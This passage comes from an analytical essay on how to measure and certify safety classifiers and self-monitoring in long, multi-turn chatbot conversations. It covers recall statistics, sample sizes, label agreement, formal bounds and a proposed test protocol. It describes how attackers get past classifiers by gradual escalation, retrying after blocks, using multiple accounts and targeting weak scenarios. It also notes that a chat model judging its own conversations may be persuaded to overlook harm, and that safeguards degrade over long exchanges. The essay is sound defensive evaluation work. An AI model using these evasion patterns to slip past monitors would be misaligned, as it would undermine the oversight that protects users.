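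The classifiers were the same in both cases, so the human results had understated what a capable attacker could achieve against them. A low attack success rate in human red teaming can therefore become outdated even if neither the classifier nor the conversations change.

### A chat model that judges its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had its chat model, Claude, assess the conversation after each reply. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes this system, called self-assessment. Claude notes whether the conversation may involve harm, what kind, how urgent it is and whether Claude refused. Users don't see the assessment, which only marks conversations for later review. Other safeguards still block requests in real time.

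Claude has already processed the conversation to answer, so rereading the entire history takes little extra computation. According to an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, the addition is about ten tokens per assessment and less than 2% of computing costs. Most conversation-level classifiers need a window, a summary or a second model to do something similar.

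On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between the two classifiers, so true recall could be higher or lower.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the expensive classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. If self-assessment also misses the other 200, its true recall is 62%. If it catches all 200, its recall is 82%. The range widens as the expensive classifier misses more harmful conversations. The expensive classifier's false alarms complicate the figure further, because self-assessment would be right not to flag them. Conversations that neither classifier flags don't affect the 78%, even though those are the ones an attacker tries to produce.

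Reading the whole conversation helps with requests spread over several turns. But the judgment is no longer independent, because the same model answers the user and judges the answer. An argument that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation is harmless.

The size of this loss depends on how often the two failures coincide. Suppose Claude complies in 10% of harmful conversations and self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations. If the failures are independent, 2.2% of harmful conversations end with an unsafe answer and no flag. If self-assessment misses every conversation in which Claude complied, the share is 10%. The overall agreement rate could be 78% in either case. Anthropic would need the miss rate for conversations in which Claude gave an unsafe answer to find out which case is closer to the truth.

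Prothom Alo also reports that when researchers removed certain fraud and cyberattack examples from the training data, self-assessment still detected 90% of such threats. This is encouraging for new topics, but the test didn't cover persistent attempts or long conversations. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around it.

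### Misses that leave no record

Anthropic's self-assessment has also found serious abuse on its live service. Prothom Alo reports that in August 2026 alone, Anthropic identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse linked to one customer and reported them to the authorities. Only a company with access to the traffic could have obtained this result. It shows that the system catches real cases, but calculating recall also requires knowing how many cases the system missed, which can't be determined from the number of flags.

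Reviewers can find harmful conversations that a classifier missed by reading unflagged ones, but they have to read a great many. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 10% of those, or one conversation in 100,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random unflagged conversations then has about a 90% chance of finding no misses. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, that chance would still be about 82%.

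Artificial data avoid this problem because the developer knows the right labels. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons content on artificial exchanges, and it caught almost 95% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. This measures recall, but only for the kinds of exchange that someone thought to write. Live traffic is unlabeled and includes kinds that nobody anticipated.

Traffic statistics also omit anything that no classifier screened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. The filters would not have flagged or refused any attack in those chats, however accurate they were elsewhere.

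Outside researchers can't repeat most of these measurements because they lack access to the commercial models' traffic and internal states. Kramár and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on Gemma 2, whose weights Google has published, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news, so others could check those results. The plain attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini, had the highest median AUROC in this comparison, 0.983, just ahead of the rolling-window probe at 0.979. But the public datasets have no shift between training and test inputs, so the part of the study that outsiders can most easily repeat doesn't test for the problem the new designs were meant to solve.

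### Company statements about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explains that parts of the chat model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows, which is not evidence of classifier drift. In its example, ChatGPT first directs a suicidal user to a hotline and, many messages later, gives an answer that violates the company's rules.

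In the same statement, OpenAI says it uses classifiers to block replies that violate the safety training, and admits that some content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity. The company was adjusting thresholds in response. OpenAI doesn't connect these misses with the length of the conversation.

In OpenAI's hotline example, the unsafe answer would reach the user only if the blocking classifier also failed to stop it. The example doesn't show whether that classifier would have caught the same answer in a short conversation.

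OpenAI has since reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. That figure describes the chat model, so it can't be used to estimate a classifier's recall. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time.

In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued more generally that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard. For example, a user might gradually present a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, through questions that may each look harmless. Anthropic recommends that another AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers, and that the tested model fail if any reply is inappropriate. It also wants developers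 to count unnecessary refusals, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

The paper is about testing chat models and doesn't measure how a safety classifier's errors change over a conversation. Its warning about automated judges also applies to classifiers, because a language model that grades replies as safe or unsafe is acting as a classifier. Such a judge may grade a harmful reply as safe because the reply includes a warning, or may favour longer answers. If chat models add more warnings or write longer replies as a conversation continues, the judge's errors could change too, as Llama Guard's may have in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

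## What evidence would support certification for multi-turn use

A certificate would state a limit on missed attacks in long hostile conversations and the conditions under which that limit holds, so that someone other than the developer could test it. None of the developers' reports includes such a limit.

### The terms of a certificate

An invented certificate for a customer-service chatbot might read as follows.

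| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Help with financial fraud |
| Classifier | Version 2.1, flagging scores above 0.62 |
| Input format | All messages from both sides, in the vendor's standard template |
| Maximum length | 20 user turns and 8,000 words |
| Attacker | One person with ten hours and one account, who sees blocks but not scores |
| Miss limit | At most 1% of hostile conversations reach a harmful answer without a flag |
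| False-alarm limit | At most 0.5% of harmless conversations flagged at any turn |

Changing any of these terms can change the error rates. When Kim turned a bulleted list of user messages into a numbered one, one guard lost 60 points of recall. The guards in LongGuard lost 50 points on average between 256 and 32,768 words.

Both limits apply to whole conversations, because false alarms accumulate over turns and an attacker needs only one harmful answer. The miss limit also includes a deadline for the flag, because a flag raised after the harmful answer can still help a human reviewer but is too late for an operator who relies on blocking.

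### Conversations needed to support a miss limit

Suppose a tester runs n independent hostile conversations and the classifier misses none. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Supporting a 1% limit on the miss rate with 95% confidence requires 299 conversations without a miss, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. In general, n conversations without a miss support a limit of about 3/n.

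Public test sets are small by this measure. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a method for making chat models safer in multi-turn conversations, uses five sets with between 500 and 1,400 dialogues each. If a classifier missed nothing, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.2% on the largest set and 0.6% on the smallest. The five sets together have 3,738 dialogues, enough for a limit of 0.1% if every dialogue were independent and relevant to the certificate.

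If a classifier has no misses in 299 test conversations, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. But this test also fails many good classifiers. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail 26% of the time. Allowing up to two misses in 628 conversations gives the same confidence, and this classifier would pass about 97% of the time.

The tester has to fix the number of conversations in advance and count every attempt at certification. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 conversations without a miss. If a developer submits 20 equally weak versions, each tested on fresh conversations, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

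### Many turns, few conversations

A tester might hope to reach 2,995 trials more cheaply by counting turns. Five hundred dialogues of ten turns contain 5,000 turns, but outcomes within a dialogue are correlated. If every pair of turns in a dialogue has correlation r, then N dialogues of m turns carry about as much information as

N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent turns. With a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 turns are worth about 909. If the classifier missed nothing, the limit on its miss rate per turn would be about 0.33%, not the 0.06% that 5,000 independent turns would support.

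Longer dialogues barely help. If each of the 500 dialogues had 100 turns, the 50,000 turns would be worth only 990 independent ones. That number can't exceed 1,000 however long the dialogues become, so raising it much further would require more dialogues.

Resampling whole dialogues is the usual way to allow for this correlation. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn test of how chat models respond to people who intend to treat themselves, does this with a bootstrap. The researchers resampled the scenarios with replacement 5,000 times, keeping each scenario's three turns and every model's responses together, and recalculated the results for each resample. The spread of the 5,000 results gives the confidence interval.

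A bootstrap fails when the classifier has missed nothing, because every resample also contains no misses and the interval runs from zero to zero. The correlation can't be estimated from such data either. The tester can avoid both problems by treating each conversation as one trial and using the exact formula. The certificate's limit is also stated per conversation.

Conversations can also be correlated with each other. If one script generates 300 dialogues with different names and products, a classifier that recognises the script will catch all 300. *ShallowDefend* accounts for this correlation in its overall average by resampling groups of dialogues that concern the same harmful behaviour. A tester should also resample dialogues in groups when they share an attacker or a template.

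### An attacker who tries again

An attacker can start a new conversation after each block, so even a 1% miss rate gives them repeated chances to get through. If the attempts are independent and the miss rate is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past the classifier is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Miss rate per conversation | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Conversations needed to support it, with no misses |
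|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

An attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts stays below 5% only if the classifier misses no more than about 0.05% of attempts. A tester would need roughly 5,840 conversations without a miss to support that rate. Limiting attempts, for example by suspending an account after several flags, may be easier than proving such a low miss rate.

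Real attempts are rarely independent. If a classifier always misses the same 1% of requests and catches the rest, repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for 100 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each block can succeed more often than independent attempts would.

### Attackers outside the sample

The calculations assume that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations the classifier will process later. A tester can sample harmless traffic this way, but nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from.

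Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is 1% on the mix of attacks used in a test. If a tenth of attacks after release use a new method that it always misses, the overall miss rate rises to 10.9%, and it approaches 100% as other attackers copy the method. The 1% rate still holds for the original mix, which few attackers now use.

An adaptive attacker deliberately changes the mix of attacks by abandoning what fails and repeating what works. The bound therefore stops applying once the attacks depend on the classifier's responses in a way that the tested ones did not. More recorded dialogues don't help, because they only make the estimate for the old mix more precise.

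Even without a new method, an attacker can choose the weakest point within the tested range. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents in 21 scenarios, shows how an average can hide such a point. Overall attack success rates were similar, at 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. In one scenario, though, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude (95% interval 36% to 80%) and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Rankings agreed only weakly across scenarios. The benchmark tested agents rather than classifiers, but a classifier's average miss rate could hide a similar weakness.

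A separate 1% limit for each of 21 scenarios would take 299 conversations per scenario, or 6,279 in total. For all 21 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises the number to about 600 per scenario, or more than 12,000 in total.

A tester can account for attackers adapting by treating each attacker's whole campaign as one trial. If 299 independent attackers each have ten hours and none succeeds, the result supports an upper limit of 1% on the success rate for similar attackers given the same time. But this test takes 2,990 hours of skilled work. If a more typical red team of 20 people has no successes, the upper limit rises to about 14%. Even the larger test wouldn't cover an attacker with a hundred hours or a better automated tool. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, beat the best results from months of bug bounties.

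### Labels good enough to count rare misses

A tester has to know which conversations were unsafe to count misses, and label errors distort a very low miss rate more than an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose 1% of the test conversations labeled unsafe are actually safe. A perfect classifier would not flag them, so it would appear to have a 1% miss rate and would have only a 5% chance of showing no misses in 299 conversations.

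Labellers who fail to recognise unsafe conversations make a bad classifier look good. If they recognise only half of the unsafe conversations that the classifier misses, then 299 conversations without an observed miss support an upper limit of about 2% on the miss rate, not 1%. Another language model that tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier may recognise almost none of them, and the test then supports no useful limit.

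*ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley's study of 15 hostile conversations with three chat models, measured how often automated judges agree. The judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, each scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). *ADVERSA* reports that pairs of judges gave identical scores 41% to 60% of the time. Most scores were 1 or 2, so two judges scoring at random in the same overall proportions would match about 38% of the time, only slightly less often than the pair that agreed least.

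The judges agreed on whether replies were safe more often than these figures suggest. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a flat refusal (1) or a softer one (2), both of which are safe. All three judges scored each of the four successful attacks at 4 or 5. However, it is unclear how much of each conversation they read. One version of *ADVERSA* reports that they received the whole conversation, but an earlier version states that they received only the current reply, which would hide any harm spread over several turns.

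Agreement between judges does not establish that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels of replies that chat models gave under attack. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. On average, they were only slightly better than guessing. One judge's AUROC on replies from Llama 3.1 ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its threshold would not have fixed the problem.

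The test was harder than ordinary labelling because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. It also left out any harmful replies that the fifth judge had missed, so the study can't show how many there were. A tester who has people check only flagged conversations would have the same problem.

### When experts disagree

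Having human experts rate each turn doesn't guarantee reliable ratings. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how chat models respond to people in suicidal crisis, using conversations that clinicians wrote. The researchers asked three clinicians to rate 492 replies turn by turn to find out whether replies got worse over a conversation, but withdrew the analysis because the ratings agreed so poorly.

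They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement A with the agreement expected by chance, C:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Agreement among clinicians, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was about 0.03 on a three-point safety rating and 0.05 on whether the reply was fit to send. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they judged the last reply of each conversation on specific criteria.

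Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. On whether a reply included a disclaimer, the clinicians agreed 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27. Few replies included a disclaimer, so raters who marked "no" nearly every time would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Rein and colleagues don't report the raw agreement for the withdrawn ratings, so that agreement might also have been high.

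High raw agreement still wouldn't make those ratings usable for counting misses, because a miss rate depends on the "unfit" labels. If clinicians each call a share s of replies unfit to send, a second clinician will confirm the first one's "unfit" label with probability s + κ(1 − s). With s at 10% and κ at 0.05, two clinicians would agree on 83% of replies, but the second would confirm only 14.5% of the first one's "unfit" labels. With κ at 0.64, the second would confirm 68%.

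More specific questions would probably improve the labels used to test a classifier. On individual criteria, the clinicians agreed most about whether a reply contained identifiable content, such as a crisis service, and less about whether it did something adequately, such as recognising distress. Similarly, asking "does this reply give a working method?" may produce better classifier labels than asking "is this turn safe?"

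The choice of judge also affects models' scores more than their ranking. When Rein and colleagues rescored 25 chat models with a different panel of automated judges, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.996, but scores fell by 4.5 points on average. That drop would hardly matter to a buyer choosing between models, but a shift of the same size in a measured miss rate would make a 1% limit meaningless.

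### Test attackers that stop attacking

An automated attacker can also make a classifier look safer than it is. In the preliminary runs of *ADVERSA*, the attacking model began to abandon its objective after about 15 turns, and between turns 20 and 30 its messages thanked the chat model for its insights.

Shorter conversations and an instruction to stay hostile reduced the problem but did not remove it. On three occasions the attacker refused to write a message, each time in a conversation with Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other two models. An ordinary model would have been a worse attacker, since GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests in earlier trials.

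Test conversations that contain no real attack weaken a certificate. If they make up a third of 299 supposedly hostile conversations, only about 199 count, and the supported limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. A tester can check for this by running the same attacker against a system with no classifier. If the attacker rarely succeeds there, its failures against the classifier are only weak evidence that the classifier works.

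The successful attacks in *ADVERSA* also came early, three in the first round and one in the second. A ten-turn test can therefore still measure mainly how a system responds to the opening message.

### Formal certificates for several turns

A mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) attempt one for chat models in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. They aim to prove a lower limit on the probability that every reply stays safe for k turns, whichever messages an attacker chooses from a fixed permitted set.

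The reliability of the worst single turn gives a lower bound for the whole conversation. If the next reply is safe with probability at least p from every safe state of the conversation, then all k replies in a conversation are safe with probability at least pᵏ. When p is 0.95, this lower bound falls to about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. To keep it above 90%, the conversation could last only two turns.

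To get a better limit, the method groups similar conversation states into clusters. It estimates how safe the model stays within each cluster and as the conversation moves between them, then searches for the worst path. The table compares these limits with results against an attacker who gradually escalates.

| Chat model | Limit, 5 turns | Stayed safe, 5 turns | Limit, 10 turns | Stayed safe, 10 turns |
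|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |

All three are older models, but even the best limit allows a 45% chance of an unsafe reply within five turns.

The formal limit also covers only edits of up to five characters to a set of reference messages. It doesn't apply when a user rewrites the request or splits it over several turns. The models did better than their limits against the escalating attacker, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an observation and that no guarantee covers such attacks.

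Part of the theory is doubtful as well. The researchers define β as the lowest probability that the next turn is safe and also keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. They present βᵏ as an improvement on pᵏ when β is greater than p. But p is the lowest probability, over the same states and messages, that the next turn is safe, with no requirement about distance, so β can never exceed it. The published estimates for Llama 2 are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, so the higher value for β must come from how the researchers estimated the two.

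The estimation is another weak point. The definitions concern the worst possible state, but the estimates come from 100 samples per cluster, and the clusters come from harmless conversations. An attacker may steer the conversation to a state unlike any of those samples. The tests are also less precise than the paper states. It puts their 95% margin of error at 5 points or less, but a 55% result in 100 trials has an exact interval of about 45% to 65%.

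The method has another problem when used to certify a classifier. The researchers used a detector based on refusal phrases and unsafe keywords to decide whether each reply was safe, so their guarantee depends on a classifier that nobody has certified.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Harmful answers are so rare in well-trained models that ordinary sampling usually finds none, and the lower bound is then zero. The method steers the model towards harmful answers to find a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. A high lower bound can disqualify a system, but a low one can't certify it, because the true probability may be much higher.

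### Safety cases and regulation

Neither sampling nor proof covers every attacker, so a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For misuse of a chatbot, the smaller claims might cover how many people will attack it, how often the classifier misses their attacks, how often the chat model complies, and how quickly the operator suspends accounts.

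Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 attempts in a year. The classifier misses 1% of attempts and the chat model complies with 10% of those, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If attempts are independent, about 95 people succeed. If the operator suspends an account after the third flagged conversation, most people get only about three attempts, and the expected number who succeed drops to about three.

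The suspension rule strengthens this argument far more than any realistic improvement in the classifier would. But it assumes that an attacker can't open many accounts, which no classifier test can check. An attacker who can open 30 accounts gets back to a success rate of about 9%.

A safety case makes its assumptions visible, so reviewers can challenge each one separately. But multiplying the failure rates of the chat model and the classifier is valid only if they fail independently, and the same attack wording may defeat both. The developer usually writes the argument and chooses the evidence, so an independent reviewer with access to the system and time to attack it would make the case more credible.

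Regulation leaves most of these choices open. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers will have to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Its security provisions also mention inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no maximum miss rate or number of turns, and many chatbot classifiers probably fall outside the high-risk category. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far those results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. An accuracy score on clean inputs would fall short of this if it were reported without its limits for long conversations and adversarial users,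 but the framework sets no acceptable miss rate.

### A test protocol

A credible test would start by freezing everything named in the certificate, including the threshold. If the developer can adjust the threshold after seeing the results, the limits no longer hold at the stated confidence.

The tester would collect hostile and harmless conversations in matched pairs, with the same topic, number of turns and approximate word count. Otherwise a classifier could score well by measuring length. The harmless conversations should include some in which people have legitimate reasons to use alarming words, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. A separate random sample of ordinary traffic would give the false-alarm rate that most users experience. If the classifier wrongly flagged 25 of 5,000 such conversations, the measured rate would be 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about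 0.3% to 0.7%, so this result wouldn't be enough to show that the true rate is at or below 0.5%.

At least two people should label each adversarial conversation against specific criteria, without seeing the classifier's output. The tester should publish the labellers' raw agreement and how often a second person confirmed an unsafe label. A third person should review every apparent miss by the classifier and a random sample of the conversations that all labellers marked safe.

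#### Errors by turn

An average over all turns can hide a brief failure, such as the one at turn 2 of Sheoran and Hao's medical dialogues. The tester should therefore plot the miss rate at each turn twice, first at the deployed threshold and then with the threshold reset at each turn to keep the false-alarm rate the same. Comparing the two curves shows whether the drift is mild enough to correct with a threshold that depends on conversation length, or severe.

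Blocking can distort these curves. Suppose a classifier always catches half of the attackers and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others at each turn. At turn 1, it misses 25% of attackers. If a block ends the conversation, only attackers from the harder group remain at turn 2, and the miss rate doubles to 50% even though the classifier's chance of catching any given attacker hasn't changed. To avoid this, the tester can record the flags without enforcing them, so every conversation runs to its full length. A separate test with real blocks is still necessary because attackers learn from being blocked.

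#### Withheld and adaptive attacks

The tester should keep some attacks secret from developers, including whole types that developers are unlikely to have trained on. A test made only of familiar types would have missed CRA-Net's weakness on attacks left out of its training. *DistressBench* offers one way to organise this. Its creators published 359 of the 718 conversations, kept the rest private, and score submitted models on the private half. The tester has to replace secret attacks regularly, because developers learn something about them from each reported score.

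Fixed attacks can't adapt to the classifier's responses, even if they are kept secret, so the protocol also needs people and automated tools that try to defeat this particular classifier. The tester should state how many hours, queries and accounts the attackers had, and whether they could see the classifier's scores, only its blocking decisions, or neither. The most useful result is the share of attackers who had succeeded after one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours. If the tester reports "no successful attack" without stating these limits, the classifier may be strong or the testing may have been brief.

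#### Retesting

The certificate should lapse when the operator changes the classifier, its threshold, its prompt template or the amount of history it receives. For an activation probe, it should also lapse when the operator updates the chat model. A new type of attack may require a retest even if the system has not changed.

Rerunning the old conversations on the new version is an easy first check, since any verdict that differs points to a specific change in behaviour. But the earlier adaptive attackers were looking for weaknesses in the old version, and the new one may have different weaknesses, so the adaptive part of the test needs fresh attempts.

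### Uses for the clean score

This protocol takes substantial resources, and testing on clean inputs first can reduce the number of classifiers that go through it. A classifier that misses 60% of plain, self-contained requests for help with fraud is a poor candidate for a certificate that allows 1% of hostile conversations to get through. A few hundred short messages are enough to detect a miss rate that high.

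The cut-off should be generous, because a classifier with moderate recall on single messages may still do well on conversations. If its errors were independent, a classifier that misses 30% of unsafe messages would miss only 0.24% of conversations containing five of them, though errors are rarely independent. A strict cut-off can also remove the best candidate. A buyer who kept only the top five classifiers on LongGuard's shortest texts would have excluded gpt-oss-safeguard, which did best on the longest.

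Screening should use recall on unsafe content and the false-alarm rate at the intended threshold, not F1 or accuracy. Among the classifiers that pass, a buyer has little reason to prefer the one with the highest score on clean inputs. Ranking them by that score would require evidence from many more systems, tested in both short and long adversarial conversations.

A clean test can also catch regressions quickly after certification. If recall on the same 1,000 short messages falls from 95% to 88% after an update, the operator can stop the release within minutes. If recall stays at 95%, the operator still has to run the longer tests.
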